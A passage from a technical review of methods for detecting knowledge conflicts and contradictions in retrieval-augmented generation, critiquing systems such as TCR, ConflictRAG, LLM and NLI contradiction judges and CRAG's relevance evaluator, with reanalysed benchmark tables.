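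Pham and Tran state the general rule with Bayes' theorem. When passage and memory disagree, the odds that the passage is right are the odds before looking at the evidence, multiplied by how much more likely the evidence is if the passage is right than if memory is. A signal that is equally likely in both cases leaves the odds unchanged. Of TCR's signals, only self-answerability can change the odds, and it describes only the memory side. None of the three scores measures how reliable the passage's source is.

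### A question has no truth value

The table above compares passages with a statement, but at answer time TCR compares each passage with the question. "What is the tallest building in the world?" contains no claim, so no passage can contradict it. The encyclopedia, blog and news passages all answer it equally directly, so a factual encoder that had learned exactly what its training was meant to teach would have no basis for scoring them differently.

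The training pairs were all statements, so the encoders never learned to compare questions either. The semantic score probably still works for questions, since a question and a statement can share a topic, but the factual score is much more doubtful.

One repair is to have the generator answer first without passages, turn its answer into a statement, and compare the passages with that statement. This would match the training data and measure context-memory conflict directly, but it would require an extra model call. *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (2026) instead trains an encoder that reads each answer together with the question, so it can use the question to identify which fact matters. Training requires answers that agree to score closer than answers that disagree, by a margin of 0.2. The score measures agreement, not truth, so two copies of the same false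 answer still land close together.

TCR's third signal, its self-answerability score, depends on the question alone, but the probe it is credited to, from Slobodkin and colleagues, measures whether a question is answerable given a passage. Answerability and self-answerability can disagree completely, so Slobodkin and colleagues' results are not evidence that TCR's score works.

Ye and colleagues also plot how the three signals change over the first 20 steps of writing an answer. They report that self-answerability rises late in misled cases. The question doesn't change during writing, so the plotted score must also depend on something else, perhaps the part of the answer already written. They suggest that the answer will succeed in 70% of cases if the factual score overtakes self-answerability before the tenth step. Even if that holds, the check happens during writing, which is too late to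 choose the passages.

### How well it detects conflicts

TCR's detection result is the strongest in the paper, with an F1 of 84.3 and an AUROC of 0.901, against 71.2 and 0.779 for prompting a language model to find conflicts. The 13.1-point gain in F1 falls within the range of 5 to 18 points that the abstract gives for all the tests.

In tests by Ye and colleagues, TCR lost 7.2 points when distractors made up 30% of the material. RAAT, which trains a model against deliberately noisy passages, lost 2.3 points more than TCR, a modest difference. The combination of the two methods was the most robust overall.

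It's not obvious how a factual encoder that compares passages with questions can perform this well. The test questions may contain enough of the disputed claim for a comparison to work. For example, "Why is Shanghai Tower the tallest building?" presupposes that it is the tallest. Or the encoder may recognise the style of misleading passages without using the question. Removing the question's contribution, as Banerjee and Usbeck did with their own detector, would distinguish the two explanations. If the encoder relies on style, its F1 would probably drop sharply on passages from real websites.

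Ye and colleagues' description of TCR's remaining errors does not fit its decision rule. They place most missed conflicts at a factual score of about 0.35 and a band of false alarms at about 0.45. But TCR reports a conflict only when the factual score is below 0.40, so a passage at 0.45 cannot cause a false alarm, and a conflict at 0.35 should be detected unless its topic score is 0.65 or lower. Swapping the two labels would make both positions fit the rule, which suggests that the plot is mislabelled. Until this is resolved, the plot can't be used to choose a better threshold.

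Ye and colleagues also compared the conflict scores with human labels on 300 queries. The correlation averaged 0.69 and was lowest, at 0.63, for Qwen3-8B, the only generator not from the Llama family. They also report a Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, of 0.66. They describe this as agreement between annotators, but the figure differs for each generator. That is possible if the annotators labelled each generator's cases separately, since a context-memory conflict depends on the model's memory. In that case, the kappa measures how consistently people label these conflicts and is not further evidence for TCR.

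### When the generator trusts its memory

Ye and colleagues grouped cases by self-answerability and measured the flip rate, the share of cases in which the generator replaced its own answer with the passage's. The flip rate was about 42% when self-answerability was below 0.3 and 4% when it was above 0.7. The same threshold appeared for all three generators. Ye and colleagues propose trusting the generator's memory above 0.7 and examining the passage otherwise.

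A separate study, *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026), supports the direction of this result. It gave models a document with a false answer and told them to answer from their own knowledge. Claude followed the document in 11.8% of cases for the facts it was least certain of, 3.0% for the middle group and 0.0% for the most certain. Every model tested resisted the false answer more on well-known facts than on obscure ones. However, the instruction to ignore the document makes this test different from ordinary RAG, and the result doesn't support 0.7 as a threshold.

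The flip rate measures what the generator did, not whether it was right. TCR feeds self-answerability to the generator and trains it to respond, so the training partly explains a strong link between the score and the generator's choices. The proposed rule is safe only when a confident model is nearly always correct. Pham and Tran tested one generator on yes-or-no questions about housing law, and it got 60% of them wrong when answering from memory. The rule can also fail when facts change. A model whose training ended in 2008 would have been confident about Taipei 101 and would have rejected the encyclopedia passage.

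Ye and colleagues also report two results that are in tension. Self-answerability is higher in corrected cases than in cases where the generator stayed wrong. But a corrected case requires a flip, and the flip rate falls as self-answerability rises, so corrected cases should tend to have lower scores.

### The end-to-end figures

Ye and colleagues use two measures of the effect on final answers. KGRR tracks knowledge-gap recovery, or how often a passage fixes something the generator didn't know or had wrong. MCOR tracks overrides by misleading passages, so lower is better. The figures below are for Llama-3-8B on ConflictTQA, one of two question sets built around conflicts. The last column comes from *Parenting* (2024), which introduced one of the rival methods. It gives the share of cases in which a smaller Llama model avoided taking an answer from an irrelevant passage, so higher is better.

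| Method | KGRR | MCOR | Robustness in the *Parenting* tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 42.4 | 19.5 | 9.5 |
| KAFT | 43.7 | 23.8 | 18.4 |
| IRCAN | 68.2 | 25.5 | 13.5 |
| RAAT | 52.6 | 37.9 | 40.7 |
| Parenting | 66.2 | 53.8 | 44.9 |
| TCR | 69.2 | 61.9 | not tested |

The MCOR column seems to report the share of misleading passages that the generator *resisted*, so a higher value would be better. Across the three generators and two question sets, TCR's MCOR is 37 to 43 points above plain prompting's, and the table marks TCR's values among the best. If a lower MCOR were better, TCR would be the worst method in the table and prompting would beat every trained method. The *Parenting* column supports the first reading because it ranks the methods in almost the same order, with only KAFT and IRCAN swapped. Ye and colleagues also describe a fall in MCOR as damage when they remove parts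 of TCR. However, this reading is a reconstruction, and the printed label marks lower values as better.

Even with the label corrected, the table does not support the abstract's figures of a 21.4-percentage-point gain in knowledge-gap recovery (KGRR) and a 29.3-point cut in misleading-context overrides (MCOR). None of the six rival methods trails TCR by 21.4 points on KGRR or differs from it by 29.3 on MCOR, on any generator or question set. TCR's KGRR is 26.0 to 28.1 points above prompting's and only 1.0 to 2.9 points above that of IRCAN, which strengthens the neurons that respond to context. The table also lists a "Llama-3-13B", a size that Meta never released in the Llama 3 family.

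The ablations, in which Ye and colleagues remove one part of TCR at a time, show these losses in points:

| Change to TCR | Loss in MCOR | Loss in KGRR |
|---|---|---|
| Remove self-answerability | about 18 | about 26 |
| Replace signal-to-noise weighting with a fixed number | 17 | 20 |
| Remove the integration of the signals | 55 | 53 |

The drop in the last row is probably too large to be good evidence for the design. TCR's highest KGRR anywhere in the table is 77.5 and its highest MCOR is 67.5. Subtracting 53 and 55 leaves at most 24.5 and 12.5, well below the lowest scores for plain prompting, 38.2 and 17.6. A system without the integration should perform roughly like one without TCR. Since it did far worse, the change probably broke something else, and the row doesn't measure what the signals contribute. The first two rows are more plausible, but both rely on the same two measures.

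A more ordinary test does not rely on the doubtful column. The generator answered questions from Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries, with only the top search result as context. TCR's accuracy was 53.7% to 56.8%, which beat the best rival by 3.6 points on Llama-3-8B, 3.4 on Qwen3-8B and 0.2 on the 13B model.

### What happened when others retrained it

TCR's code is public, but its trained weights and training data are not, so Pham and Tran followed the published recipe on Llama-3.1-8B. They first had to fix three faults in the code. One script had an indentation error, the second training stage saved its parameters under names that the third stage did not look for, and the default number of soft tokens was 5 instead of the paper's 20. They also used a Qwen model instead of GPT-4o to write the training sentences.

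They tested TCR on GRACE, their benchmark of questions about a knowledge graph, which is a database of linked facts. Each question appears four times, with the graph facts correct, missing, wrong, or both correct and wrong. The score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, and abstaining counts as zero.

| Facts given to the generator | Plain reader | TCR |
|---|---|---|
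| Correct | 55.7 | 56.7 |
| Answer missing | 31.7 | 24.7 |
| Wrong | −19.1 | −41.5 |
| Correct and wrong together | 41.8 | 27.9 |
| Overall | 27.5 | 17.0 |

The plain reader is the same model with an ordinary prompt that lets it decline. TCR matched it when the facts were correct and did worse in every other case, with the largest gap when the facts were wrong, the case TCR is designed to handle. This also makes the MCOR puzzle harder to resolve. The table's internal evidence suggests that TCR resists misleading context, but in the only outside test it followed wrong context more often than the plain reader did.

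The comparison is not entirely fair to TCR, because its encoders learned from sentences and GRACE supplies isolated graph facts. Pham and Tran were also promoting a competing method. The scoring favours systems that abstain, and the plain reader abstained on 68% of the wrong-fact questions that it could answer from memory. The result also depends on how list-like answers are scored. A rule that kept only the first part of such answers gave the plain reader 14.0, below TCR's 17.0, because Llama often put its actual answer second. Pham and Tran's final rule uses the whole answer, which is more sensible, but they adopted it after finding the problem.

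They also ran TCR on ClashEval, a set of questions whose documents mostly contain altered facts. When the whole answer counted, TCR scored about −54.7 and the plain reader −40.2. Under the scoring rule they had registered beforehand, TCR's score hardly changed but the plain reader's was −70.2, so their order depends on the scoring rule.

### What to keep

Measuring topic and factual agreement separately is still sound, because *Focus On Facts* and the exploratory test both found that training or a projection can separate facts from wording. The encoders' detection score of 84.3 on Ye and colleagues' own test sets is promising but still needs an independent check, since Pham and Tran measured final answers, not detection. The end-to-end gains are too inconsistent to rely on, and developers should not copy the 0.65, 0.40 and 0.7 thresholds.

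For a system that has to find conflicts now, the safer way to use TCR's idea is to compare individual claims, either from two passages or from one passage and the answer the generator gives without retrieval. The system scores agreement only after the topic score shows that both claims are about the same thing.

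## Finding contradictions between passages

TCR's factual score is hard to apply at answer time because a question contains no claim for a passage to contradict. Comparing two passages avoids this problem because both contain claims. The detector must then decide whether both can be true, and it may have to compare many pairs for each question.

### The number of comparisons

Comparing every pair among k passages takes k(k − 1)/2 contradiction checks, so five passages need 10 checks and ten passages need 45. Ten short model calls per question are feasible, although the reader has to wait for them. Checking a whole collection is much harder. In *CLASH*, Sami, Tang and colleagues (2026) split 100 human-resources documents from a local government into 1,755 clauses, which make about 1.5 million pairs. Even 30 to 100 statements need 435 to 4,950 calls, according to *Global Consistency Repair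 for Natural-Language Claim Sets* (2026), and several times more if the system repeats each call because the model's verdicts vary.

Checking every pair of passages can still miss a contradiction. *Contradiction Detection in RAG Systems* (2025) has a category for conditional contradictions, in which two documents conflict only given a third. Suppose three passages read "The Burj Khalifa is the tallest building in the world", "The world's tallest building is in Abu Dhabi" and "The Burj Khalifa is in Dubai". No two of them conflict, but they can't all be true. Checking every group of three would take 10 calls for five passages and 1,140 for twenty.

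The alternative is to give one model all the passages at once. Khatri and colleagues did this with their 11 small models, which read all the search results for a query together, about nine on average. To test whether the models could detect a single bad source, they took 96 queries whose results agreed and rewrote one result to state a wrong answer. Gemini 3.8 Flash labelled 28% of the altered sets "no conflict", and the small models did so for 15% to 59%. The three models that missed the fewest conflicts also gave 42% to 58% of the unaltered sets some label other than "no conflict". Shuffling the results changed the label for 5% to 42% of queries, depending on the small model. Sami and colleagues also found many false positives when they gave language models whole policy documents and asked for every internal contradiction. The models found more than 90% of the planted contradictions, but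 fewer than 14% of the contradictions they reported were real. Comparing passages in pairs takes more model calls, but each call is a much narrower task.

### ConflictRAG's two stages

Wang and colleagues designed the detector in ConflictRAG to avoid most of the LLM calls. For each pair, a small embedding model turns the question joined to the first passage into a vector *e*₁ of 384 numbers, and the question joined to the second passage into *e*₂. The system then lines up four blocks of numbers:

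f = [e₁ ; e₂ ; |e₁ − e₂| ; e₁ ⊙ e₂]

The third block holds the size of the difference at each position and the fourth holds the product, so *f* has 4 × 384 = 1,536 numbers. If the embeddings had only two numbers each, say (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8), *f* would be (0.6, 0.8, 0.6, −0.8, 0, 1.6, 0.36, −0.64). The last two numbers add up to −0.28, which is the cosine of the two vectors. Cosine similarity keeps only that sum, but the classifier receives each product separately, so it can learn to give more weight to a disagreement at the second position than to one at the first.

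The classifier is a small neural network with two outputs. The first predicts whether two passages conflict, and the second labels the pair as no conflict, factual conflict, temporal conflict or conflict of opinion. Wang and colleagues trained it on 3,000 pairs of passages from ConflictQA, a question set built around conflicts between evidence and a model's memory. They paired passages that support opposing answers to the same question. They left the embedding model unchanged, so this stage runs on a CPU. When the first output's confidence is below 0.7, GPT-4o-mini judges the pair again.

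They measured three options on 5,000 pairs from NQ-Conflict, a benchmark they made by planting conflicts:

| Option | Accuracy | Latency | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM judges every pair | 95.1% | 2,340 ms | $34.00 |
| Classifier alone | 89.2% | 120 ms | $0 |
| Classifier, with uncertain pairs going to the LLM | 90.8% | 845 ms | $12.80 |

The combination costs 62% less than the LLM alone and takes about a third of the time. But it is only 1.6 points more accurate than the classifier, compared with 5.9 points for the LLM alone.

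Sending the classifier's low-confidence pairs to the LLM was no more accurate than sending random pairs would have been. The classifier handled 73% of the pairs, and if the system had sent a random 27% to the LLM, the expected accuracy would have been 0.73 × 89.2 + 0.27 × 95.1 = 90.8%, the same as the reported figure. Either the classifier's confidence predicts its mistakes poorly, or its low-confidence pairs are hard for the LLM too. A stricter threshold doesn't fix this, since accuracy stayed between 89.5% and 91.3% for every threshold from 0.5 to 0.9.

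Hand-overs can work better than this. Khatri and colleagues found that passing the least confident quarter of queries to Gemini beat passing a random quarter for 10 of their 11 models, by up to 4.9 points. The exception, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna Decisions, was one of the most accurate models in the test, so an accurate model doesn't always give useful confidence scores. For ConflictRAG, judging every pair with the LLM costs 6.8 cents per question, while the combination costs 2.6 cents. Judging every pair seems worth the extra 4.2 cents where a missed conflict matters.

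The combined detector has a precision of 92.1%, a recall of 85.6% and an F1 of 88.7%. Given these figures and the accuracy, about 42% of the test pairs must have conflicted, which is probably a far higher share than in an ordinary set of retrieved passages. If only 2% of pairs conflicted, precision would fall to about 25% at the same error rates.

The second output, which has four labels, was correct for 74.3% of pairs. Its F1 was 0.823 for temporal conflicts, 0.798 for factual conflicts, 0.790 for no conflict and 0.685 for opinion conflicts. Wang and colleagues attribute the low opinion score to the unclear border between fact and opinion. The training method may also contribute, because pairing passages by opposing answers identifies conflicts but not their type, and Wang and colleagues don't explain where the type labels came from.

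They also ran the detector, without retraining it, on AmbigQA, a set of questions with more than one reading. Its conflict F1 fell from 88.7% to 83.4% and its accuracy on types fell from 74.3% to 65.7%, which are fairly small losses for a new dataset. But it isn't obvious that a detector should report conflicts for such questions at all. Cattan and colleagues define different answers to an underspecified question as complementary information, which the system should combine.

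### An LLM judge on four kinds of text

Zahweh and colleagues tested the judge behind their upload check, also GPT-4o-mini, on four kinds of text, roughly in order of difficulty.

The first kind, single sentences, came from FEVER, which contains claims that people checked against Wikipedia, and SICK, which contains pairs of short sentences labelled as contradiction, entailment or neutral. From each set, the researchers took 450 conflicting pairs, 450 agreeing pairs and 150 pairs in which one sentence does not settle whether the other is true. The judge's F1 was 81.2% on FEVER and 95.0% on SICK. These conditions were favourable because the researchers had adjusted the prompt on other samples from the same two sets.

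The second was passages with several claims, in a set called FEVER-MC. Each pair consists of the opening of a Wikipedia article, about 4.5 sentences long, and a passage of one, two, four or six claims about the same subject. In half the pairs the article supports every claim, and in the other half it refutes exactly one. The 300 articles stay the same throughout, so only the number of claims changes.

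For the third, the researchers built PDF files from NQ-Swap, a question set whose makers replaced the answer in each passage with another name of the same type. They assembled 100 documents of five passages each, then made a revised version of each document with the replaced answer in two of its passages. They uploaded all 200 files through the working system. Two chunks count as a conflict if they come from different versions of the same document and both contain the answer that changed.

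The fourth test used real contradictions. *WikiContradict* (2024) collects 253 cases that Wikipedia editors identified and annotators then labelled. Zahweh and colleagues used the 190 that involve two different passages. All 190 are conflicts, so the test measures recall but not false alarms.

The table also shows the judge that the system uses at question time.

| Test | Upload judge: precision | Upload judge: recall | Question-time judge: precision | Question-time judge: recall |
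|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER sentences | 79.4% | 83.1% | 79.3% | 81.1% |
| SICK sentences | 95.5% | 94.4% | 82.9% | 99.3% |
| FEVER-MC, six claims | 81.9% | 84.3% | 80.4% | 52.0% |
| PDF chunks | 95.1% | 78.7% | 69.2% | 65.3% |
| WikiContradict | – | 67.4% | – | 61.1% |

The two results in the PDF row are not directly comparable because the upload judge checked the 617 pairs that passed its similarity filter, while the question-time judge checked 2,902 pairs from the top five chunks.

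Most of the upload judge's false alarms on single sentences involve neutral pairs. The judge wrongly reported a conflict for 30.7% of the neutral FEVER pairs, in which the evidence doesn't settle the claim, and for 11.3% of the pairs in which the evidence supports it. On SICK, 19 of its 20 false alarms were neutral pairs. This matters because retrieved passages often share a topic without addressing the same fact, as the Merdeka and Burj Khalifa passages do. If all 600 non-conflicting FEVER pairs had been neutral, precision would have been about 67% instead of 79.4%.

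Longer passages caused more false alarms but barely changed recall. The judge found a refuted claim among five true ones almost as often (84.3%) as a refuted claim on its own (85.3%). False alarms rose from 22 to 56 of the 300 consistent passages, which lowered precision from 92.1% to 81.9%. The judge has more chances to make a mistake when it compares more claims.

The upload judge was very precise in the PDF test, partly because most of the pairs without a conflict were easy. Of these 396 pairs, 333 were near-copies of unchanged text, and the judge wrongly flagged five of them (1.5%). The other 63 pairs came from different documents, and it wrongly flagged four of those (6.3%).

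The judge's misses in the PDF test are more worrying. They were typically pairs of chunks identical except for one name or number. The judge mentioned the difference in its written reasoning but treated it as immaterial. The two product specifications that differ only in maximum load are this kind of pair. Cosine similarity also does badly on such pairs, so adding an LLM judge after an embedding filter doesn't remove the weakness.

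On WikiContradict, the judge found 75.2% of the explicit contradictions but only 53.6% of those that require some reasoning. The similarity filter would have passed only 84.2% of the pairs to the judge, those scoring above its threshold of 0.55. Together, the filter and judge would catch 59.5% of the contradictions. This is slightly more than the 56.7% expected from multiplying the filter's pass rate by the judge's overall detection rate, because the judge would have missed about half of the removed pairs anyway.

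Zahweh and colleagues wrote the question-time judge to be stricter. Its prompt accepts a conflict only if the two chunks concern the same entity, time period and attribute, and give values that exclude each other. This did not make it more precise. It matched the upload judge on FEVER and reported conflicts in 49% of SICK's neutral pairs. On FEVER-MC, its recall fell from 86.3% with one claim to 52.0% with six. The researchers think the four conditions make the judge compare only one pair of matching claims, so it misses a conflict elsewhere if that pair agrees. They recommend using the upload prompt at question time as well.

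The developers can't tune either judge with a confidence threshold, because the stated confidence of every conflict verdict on FEVER and SICK was between 0.85 and 0.99. They can change the balance between misses and false alarms only by rewriting the prompt, and the question-time judge is an example of how unpredictable the effects of rewriting it are.

### NLI models, LLM judges and combinations

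NLI models seem well suited to finding contradictions because they are much smaller than general language models and return a probability for each label, but they are trained on everyday sentences. Brackin (2026) reviews their results on legal text in *Privacy Washing* and notes that models with more than 90% accuracy on general tests do much worse there. One reached only 66.34% on a task about statutes.

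Sami and colleagues compared NLI with LLM judges on the same candidate pairs. They took 150 real clauses from two sets of policy documents, wrote a contradicting clause for each, and hid it in the same document or another one. The table gives the F1 for each detector.

| Detector | Local government | University |
|---|---|---|
| NLI model (DeBERTa) | 0.611 | 0.469 |
| Phi-4, reading the two clauses alone | 0.453 | 0.165 |
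| GPT-5.1, reading the two clauses alone | 0.771 | 0.705 |
| GPT-5.1, reading the surrounding clauses too | 0.840 | 0.869 |

The abstract of *CLASH* reports a best F1 of 0.340 for NLI, but that figure fits only the results on its third set, a collection of contracts, where NLI reached about 0.33 and LLM judges 0.89 to 0.92. NLI trails a strong judge on every set, but the gap on the other sets is smaller than the abstract suggests.

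An LLM judge isn't necessarily better, either. Phi-4, a smaller model from Microsoft, accepted every candidate pair when it read the clauses alone, possibly because the prompt described the pairs as likely contradictions. With five clauses of context on each side, its F1 rose to 0.747 and 0.674.

Context also cut GPT-5.1's false alarms on the government documents from 29 to 5, but the model missed five more true contradictions. Policies often state a general rule in one clause and the exception in the next, and a judge that reads only the rule will report a conflict with any clause that applies the exception. But judges that could search for more evidence did worse than the one with a fixed window, and Sami and colleagues think the extra material helped them explain away real conflicts.

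The study's results look better than they would be in practice, for two reasons. The researchers did not count a pair as a false alarm if it matched a planted clause with an unrelated real one, which removed 184 of the 490 government candidates from the scoring. The judges also did better within one document than across two, which is the more common case for retrieved passages. On the government set, they found 82% to 94% of the contradictions within a document but only 55% to 59% of those between documents.

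Mantravadi, Dalmia and colleagues (2025), in *LegalWiz*, combined the two tools. They generated 50 legal documents for a fictional aerospace company and planted contradictions of six types in them. Their hybrid detector takes a verdict from an NLI model (1 for contradiction, 0 otherwise) and one from GPT-4o, and weights each by its stated confidence *p*:

score = (p_NLI · verdict_NLI + p_LLM · verdict_LLM) / (p_NLI + p_LLM)

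A pair counts as a contradiction if the score is above 0.5. When the NLI model and GPT-4o agree, the score is 0 or 1. When they disagree, the more confident model's answer determines the result. For example, if the NLI model predicts a contradiction with confidence 0.9 and GPT-4o predicts none with confidence 0.8, the score is 0.9 / 1.7 = 0.53, so the pair counts as a contradiction.

| Detector | Same document: precision | Same document: recall | Different documents: precision | Different documents: recall |
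|---|---|---|---|---|
| NLI | 37.3% | 81.6% | 16.0% | 66.7% |
| GPT-4o | 74.4% | 76.3% | 31.9% | 88.2% |
| Hybrid | 89.5% | 89.5% | 66.1% | 76.5% |

Across different documents, F1 is 25.9% for the NLI model, 46.9% for GPT-4o and 70.9% for the hybrid. The simple rule works well because the two tools make different mistakes. The published rates imply about 178 false alarms by the NLI model, 96 by GPT-4o and 20 by the hybrid. The hybrid always reports a contradiction when both tools do, so they shared at most about 20 false alarms.

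The recall figures are less reliable. Mantravadi and colleagues built the test set from the detectors' alarms and the contradictions the researchers had planted, so it omits any accidental contradiction that every detector missed. The rule also depends on stated confidence. If GPT-4o always states high confidence, as Zahweh and colleagues found with GPT-4o-mini, the rule will rarely choose the NLI model's answer when the two disagree.

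*Policy Central* (Baker, Kuo and Pollas, 2026) tested detectors on 302 pairs of real sections from one police department's policies, including 26 pairs that conflict. An NLI model without further training found 65.4% of the conflicts, while Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight language model, found 88.5% with a four-line prompt and no examples. An NLI model is therefore a risky first filter, because it may discard about a third of the conflicts before the more accurate LLM reads them. The LegalWiz pipeline reduces this risk by also sending GPT-4o the pairs on which the NLI model is unsure.

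### Finding the pair in a collection

With five retrieved passages, a system can judge all ten pairs. A check across a whole collection has to choose which pairs to judge, usually by similarity, and this step can miss more conflicts than the judge does. Baker and colleagues found that the partner of a conflicting section was among its ten nearest neighbours in only 57.1% of cases, compared with 84.6% for sections that repeat each other. In their collection, one rule forbids narcotics officers to wear uniform off duty and another requires uniform on extra-duty jobs, but neither of these conflicting rules is among the other's 20 nearest neighbours. With a judge that recognises 73.1% of conflicts, the whole pipeline would find about 0.571 × 0.731 = 42%. The 57.1% figure is rough because it is based on only 14 conflicting pairs.

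Brackin's study of contradictions inside privacy policies supports the same conclusion. When he dropped the similarity threshold, a panel of three language models confirmed contradictions among the previously excluded pairs at a similar rate to the others. The share of companies with at least one confirmed contradiction rose from 13.0% to 20.3% in his newer set of policies. But no expert has checked the panel's verdicts, so some of the additional cases may be false alarms.

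Sami and colleagues partly address this by having a language model write, for each clause, an imaginary clause that would contradict it. They then rank candidates by the average of their cosine similarities to the original clause and to the invented one. If the original clause prohibits something, a clause that permits it will usually be closer to the invented clause than to the original. On the government documents, this method raised the share of planted contradictions with a correct clause among the top 20 from 81% to 88%. On the university documents, the share was already 98%.

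### Errors when checking one claim at a time

In *ConflictScore*, Liu, Halfaker and colleagues (2026) check answers that a model has already written, so their tool can't catch conflicts before the model answers. But its comparison step would also work on retrieved passages, and they examined its errors closely. They split an answer into single claims and, for each claim, have a language model label every source document as supporting, contradicting or irrelevant. A claim is in conflict if at least one document supports it and at least one contradicts it.

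With Gemini 3.5 Flash as the judge, this found conflicts with a precision of 98.0% and a recall of 90.1% on 2,293 test cases. The precision overstates how well the method works, because in four of the five test sets, the cases without a conflict pair a claim with its own supporting document and two random documents on other subjects. In the fifth set, which covers contested questions and uses real web pages, the judge correctly found no conflict in 83.5% of the conflict-free cases.

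Liu and colleagues then inspected 50 randomly chosen errors:

- 28 came from wrong labels in the source datasets, for example because an answer had become outdated;
- 11 came from documents that contradict themselves;
- 6 were mistakes of inference by the model;
- 5 came from confusion between people or things with similar names.

More than half of the apparent errors were therefore mistakes in the test, and some of the others are debatable. In one of those, the dataset labels a passage about General Sir Thomas Monteath Douglas as contradicting a claim about a different Thomas Douglas. The model classified the passage as irrelevant, which seems the better answer.

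Documents that contradict themselves are a problem for any detector that gives one label per passage. In a web page on whether "pled" is a correct past tense of "plead", the writer advises "pleaded" but then allows "pled" because many people use it. The page therefore both supports and contradicts the claim that "pled" is correct. Splitting passages into individual claims before comparing them would help.

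One of the inference mistakes resembles the misses that Zahweh and colleagues describe. A test passage placed Brownsea Island "in Christine Ohuruogu opposite the town of Poole", because the dataset had replaced the harbour's name with an athlete's. The model still labelled the passage as supporting the claim that the island is in Poole Harbour.

### What a contradiction label leaves out

A "contradiction" label indicates that two passages disagree, but not whether the disagreement comes from a difference in time, scope or opinion. The generator needs to answer differently in each case.

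The prompts described above have the most trouble with differences in time. The Burj Khalifa passage and the 2006 Taipei 101 report concern different periods, so a judge that counts only contradictions within the same period, as the question-time judge of Zahweh and colleagues does, should conclude that they don't conflict. That is logically correct, but a generator asked for the tallest building today still needs a warning about the older report. If the judge never receives the date, it will probably report a contradiction without indicating that the newer passage should be preferred.

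Supplying dates may not be enough. Khatri and colleagues removed every publication date from the search results, and in a separate test added a ranking by age. Neither change significantly affected any small model's accuracy. The researchers suggest that the models recognise outdated sources by their content, such as the words "former" or "as of". The Taipei report contains no such words. Comparing the dates in ordinary code is safer, once a detector has established that the passages disagree.

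A statement's scope is the range of cases it covers. Sami and colleagues count two clauses as contradictory only if some situation falls under both and no course of action satisfies both. A leave rule for faculty and a stricter one for temporary staff don't conflict, because they never apply to the same person. Cutting documents into chunks often removes information about scope. For example, "The supervisor shall approve all requests" could concern leave, overtime or purchases, and only the heading or the neighbouring clauses show which. Sami and colleagues therefore have a language model write one sentence about what each clause covers, and they add it to the start of the clause before computing the embedding. In the university documents, this raised the share of contradictions with a correct clause among the top 20 from 74% to 98%.

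When passages differ in opinion, both can be reasonable and neither needs correcting. Khatri and colleagues found that a yes-or-no question can't separate these cases from complementary answers. They asked Jev 1.13, a small model, whether all the answers could be correct, and it gave "yes" an average probability of 0.81 for complementary answers and 0.69 for contested topics. When they used this question to sort the queries, the model labelled 89 of 102 contested topics as complementary. It did much better when it chose directly among the five types.

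The definitions of Cattan and colleagues suggest why, since they depend on the question as much as on the passages. "Outdated" and "misinformation" require a question with a verifiable answer, while "complementary" covers underspecified questions. A judge that sees two passages without the question therefore lacks information it needs. Missing information may also explain why contested topics were among the easier types for most of the models Khatri and colleagues tested, which read the question with all its sources, but the hardest for ConflictRAG's classifier, which sees the question with only two passages at a time.

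Misinformation remains the least reliable label. When Khatri and colleagues planted a false source, the small models chose "misinformation" for only 7% to 67% of the altered sets, and Gemini 3.8 Flash chose it for 52%. The probability the small models assigned to misinformation was more informative, separating altered from unaltered sets with an AUROC of 0.66 to 0.86. A developer could therefore catch more false sources by flagging sets at a lower probability, even when misinformation is not the top-ranked label.

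## Classifying single passages as relevant or irrelevant

Two passages can agree and both be useless. Two copies of the building-society definition would pass any contradiction check, so a system also needs to compare each passage with the question. A relevance classifier does this one passage at a time. Deciding what "relevant" should mean is harder. A passage may name the right person but lack the answer. It may also contain the answer but add nothing, because the generator can already answer correctly without it.

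### CRAG's evaluator

Corrective RAG, or CRAG, is an early system built around such a check. In *Corrective Retrieval Augmented Generation*, Yan, Gu and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned T5-large, a 770-million-parameter language model, to read a question with one passage and output a relevance score between −1 and 1. The training questions came from PopQA, a set of short questions about people, places and works. PopQA records which Wikipedia page each question is about, so passages traced to that page served as positive examples, labeled 1. Other search results for the same question served as negative examples, labeled −1.

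Two thresholds turn the scores into an action. On PopQA they are 0.59 and −0.99.

- If at least one passage scores above 0.59, the verdict is "correct". CRAG splits the passages into strips of a few sentences, scores each strip with the same evaluator, drops those below −0.5 and gives the generator at most five.
- If every passage scores below −0.99, the verdict is "incorrect". CRAG discards them all and searches the web.
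- In all other cases the verdict is "ambiguous", and CRAG uses both the trimmed passages and a web search.

Suppose the search for the tallest building returned only the building-society and Merdeka passages, and they scored −1 and −0.2. The verdict would be "ambiguous", because −0.2 is above the lower threshold. That threshold is so close to the bottom of the scale that one slightly doubtful passage rules out "incorrect". Yan and colleagues also had to change the thresholds between datasets, using 0.95 and −0.91 for biographies and 0.5 and −0.91 for health claims and science questions.

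The evaluator judged the retrieval results correctly for 84.3% of PopQA questions, compared with 58.0% to 64.7% for ChatGPT with three different prompts. The evaluator had an advantage because it had trained on other questions from the same set. The tasks also differed, since the prompts asked ChatGPT whether a passage had the exact information needed, while the evaluator had learned to recognise the page about the question's subject.

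With Llama 2 7B as the generator, CRAG raised accuracy on PopQA from 50.5% with ordinary RAG to 54.9%. Removing any one of the three actions lowered accuracy by 0.5 to 1.7 points. Removing the step that trims passages into strips lowered it by 5.1 points, to slightly below ordinary RAG. Trimming therefore seems to matter more than the three-way verdict.

A few months earlier, Asai, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Self-RAG*, had trained the generator itself to mark each passage as relevant or irrelevant. The relevance marker is one of four types, and GPT-4 labelled 4,000 to 20,000 examples for each type. A smaller model trained on these labels then added markers to the generator's training text. When answering, the generator writes a separate continuation from each passage, and the probability of the "relevant" marker helps decide which one to keep. The method works only with a generator trained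 this way. When Yan and colleagues tried it with ordinary Llama 2, accuracy on PopQA was 29.0%.

### What the evaluator learned

In *Open-Source Reproduction and Explainability Analysis of Corrective Retrieval Augmented Generation*, Yalavarthi (2026) rebuilt CRAG with the original evaluator, a different generator (Phi-3-mini) and Wikipedia in place of Google. On 1,385 PopQA questions, the system reached 54.4%, compared with 51.4% for a baseline that used only the top search result. The table splits the 54.4% by verdict. Web search was not running, so the generator answered from memory after an "incorrect" verdict.

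| Evaluator's verdict | Questions | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 754 | 78.1% |
| Ambiguous | 379 | 19.3% |
| Incorrect | 252 | 36.1% |

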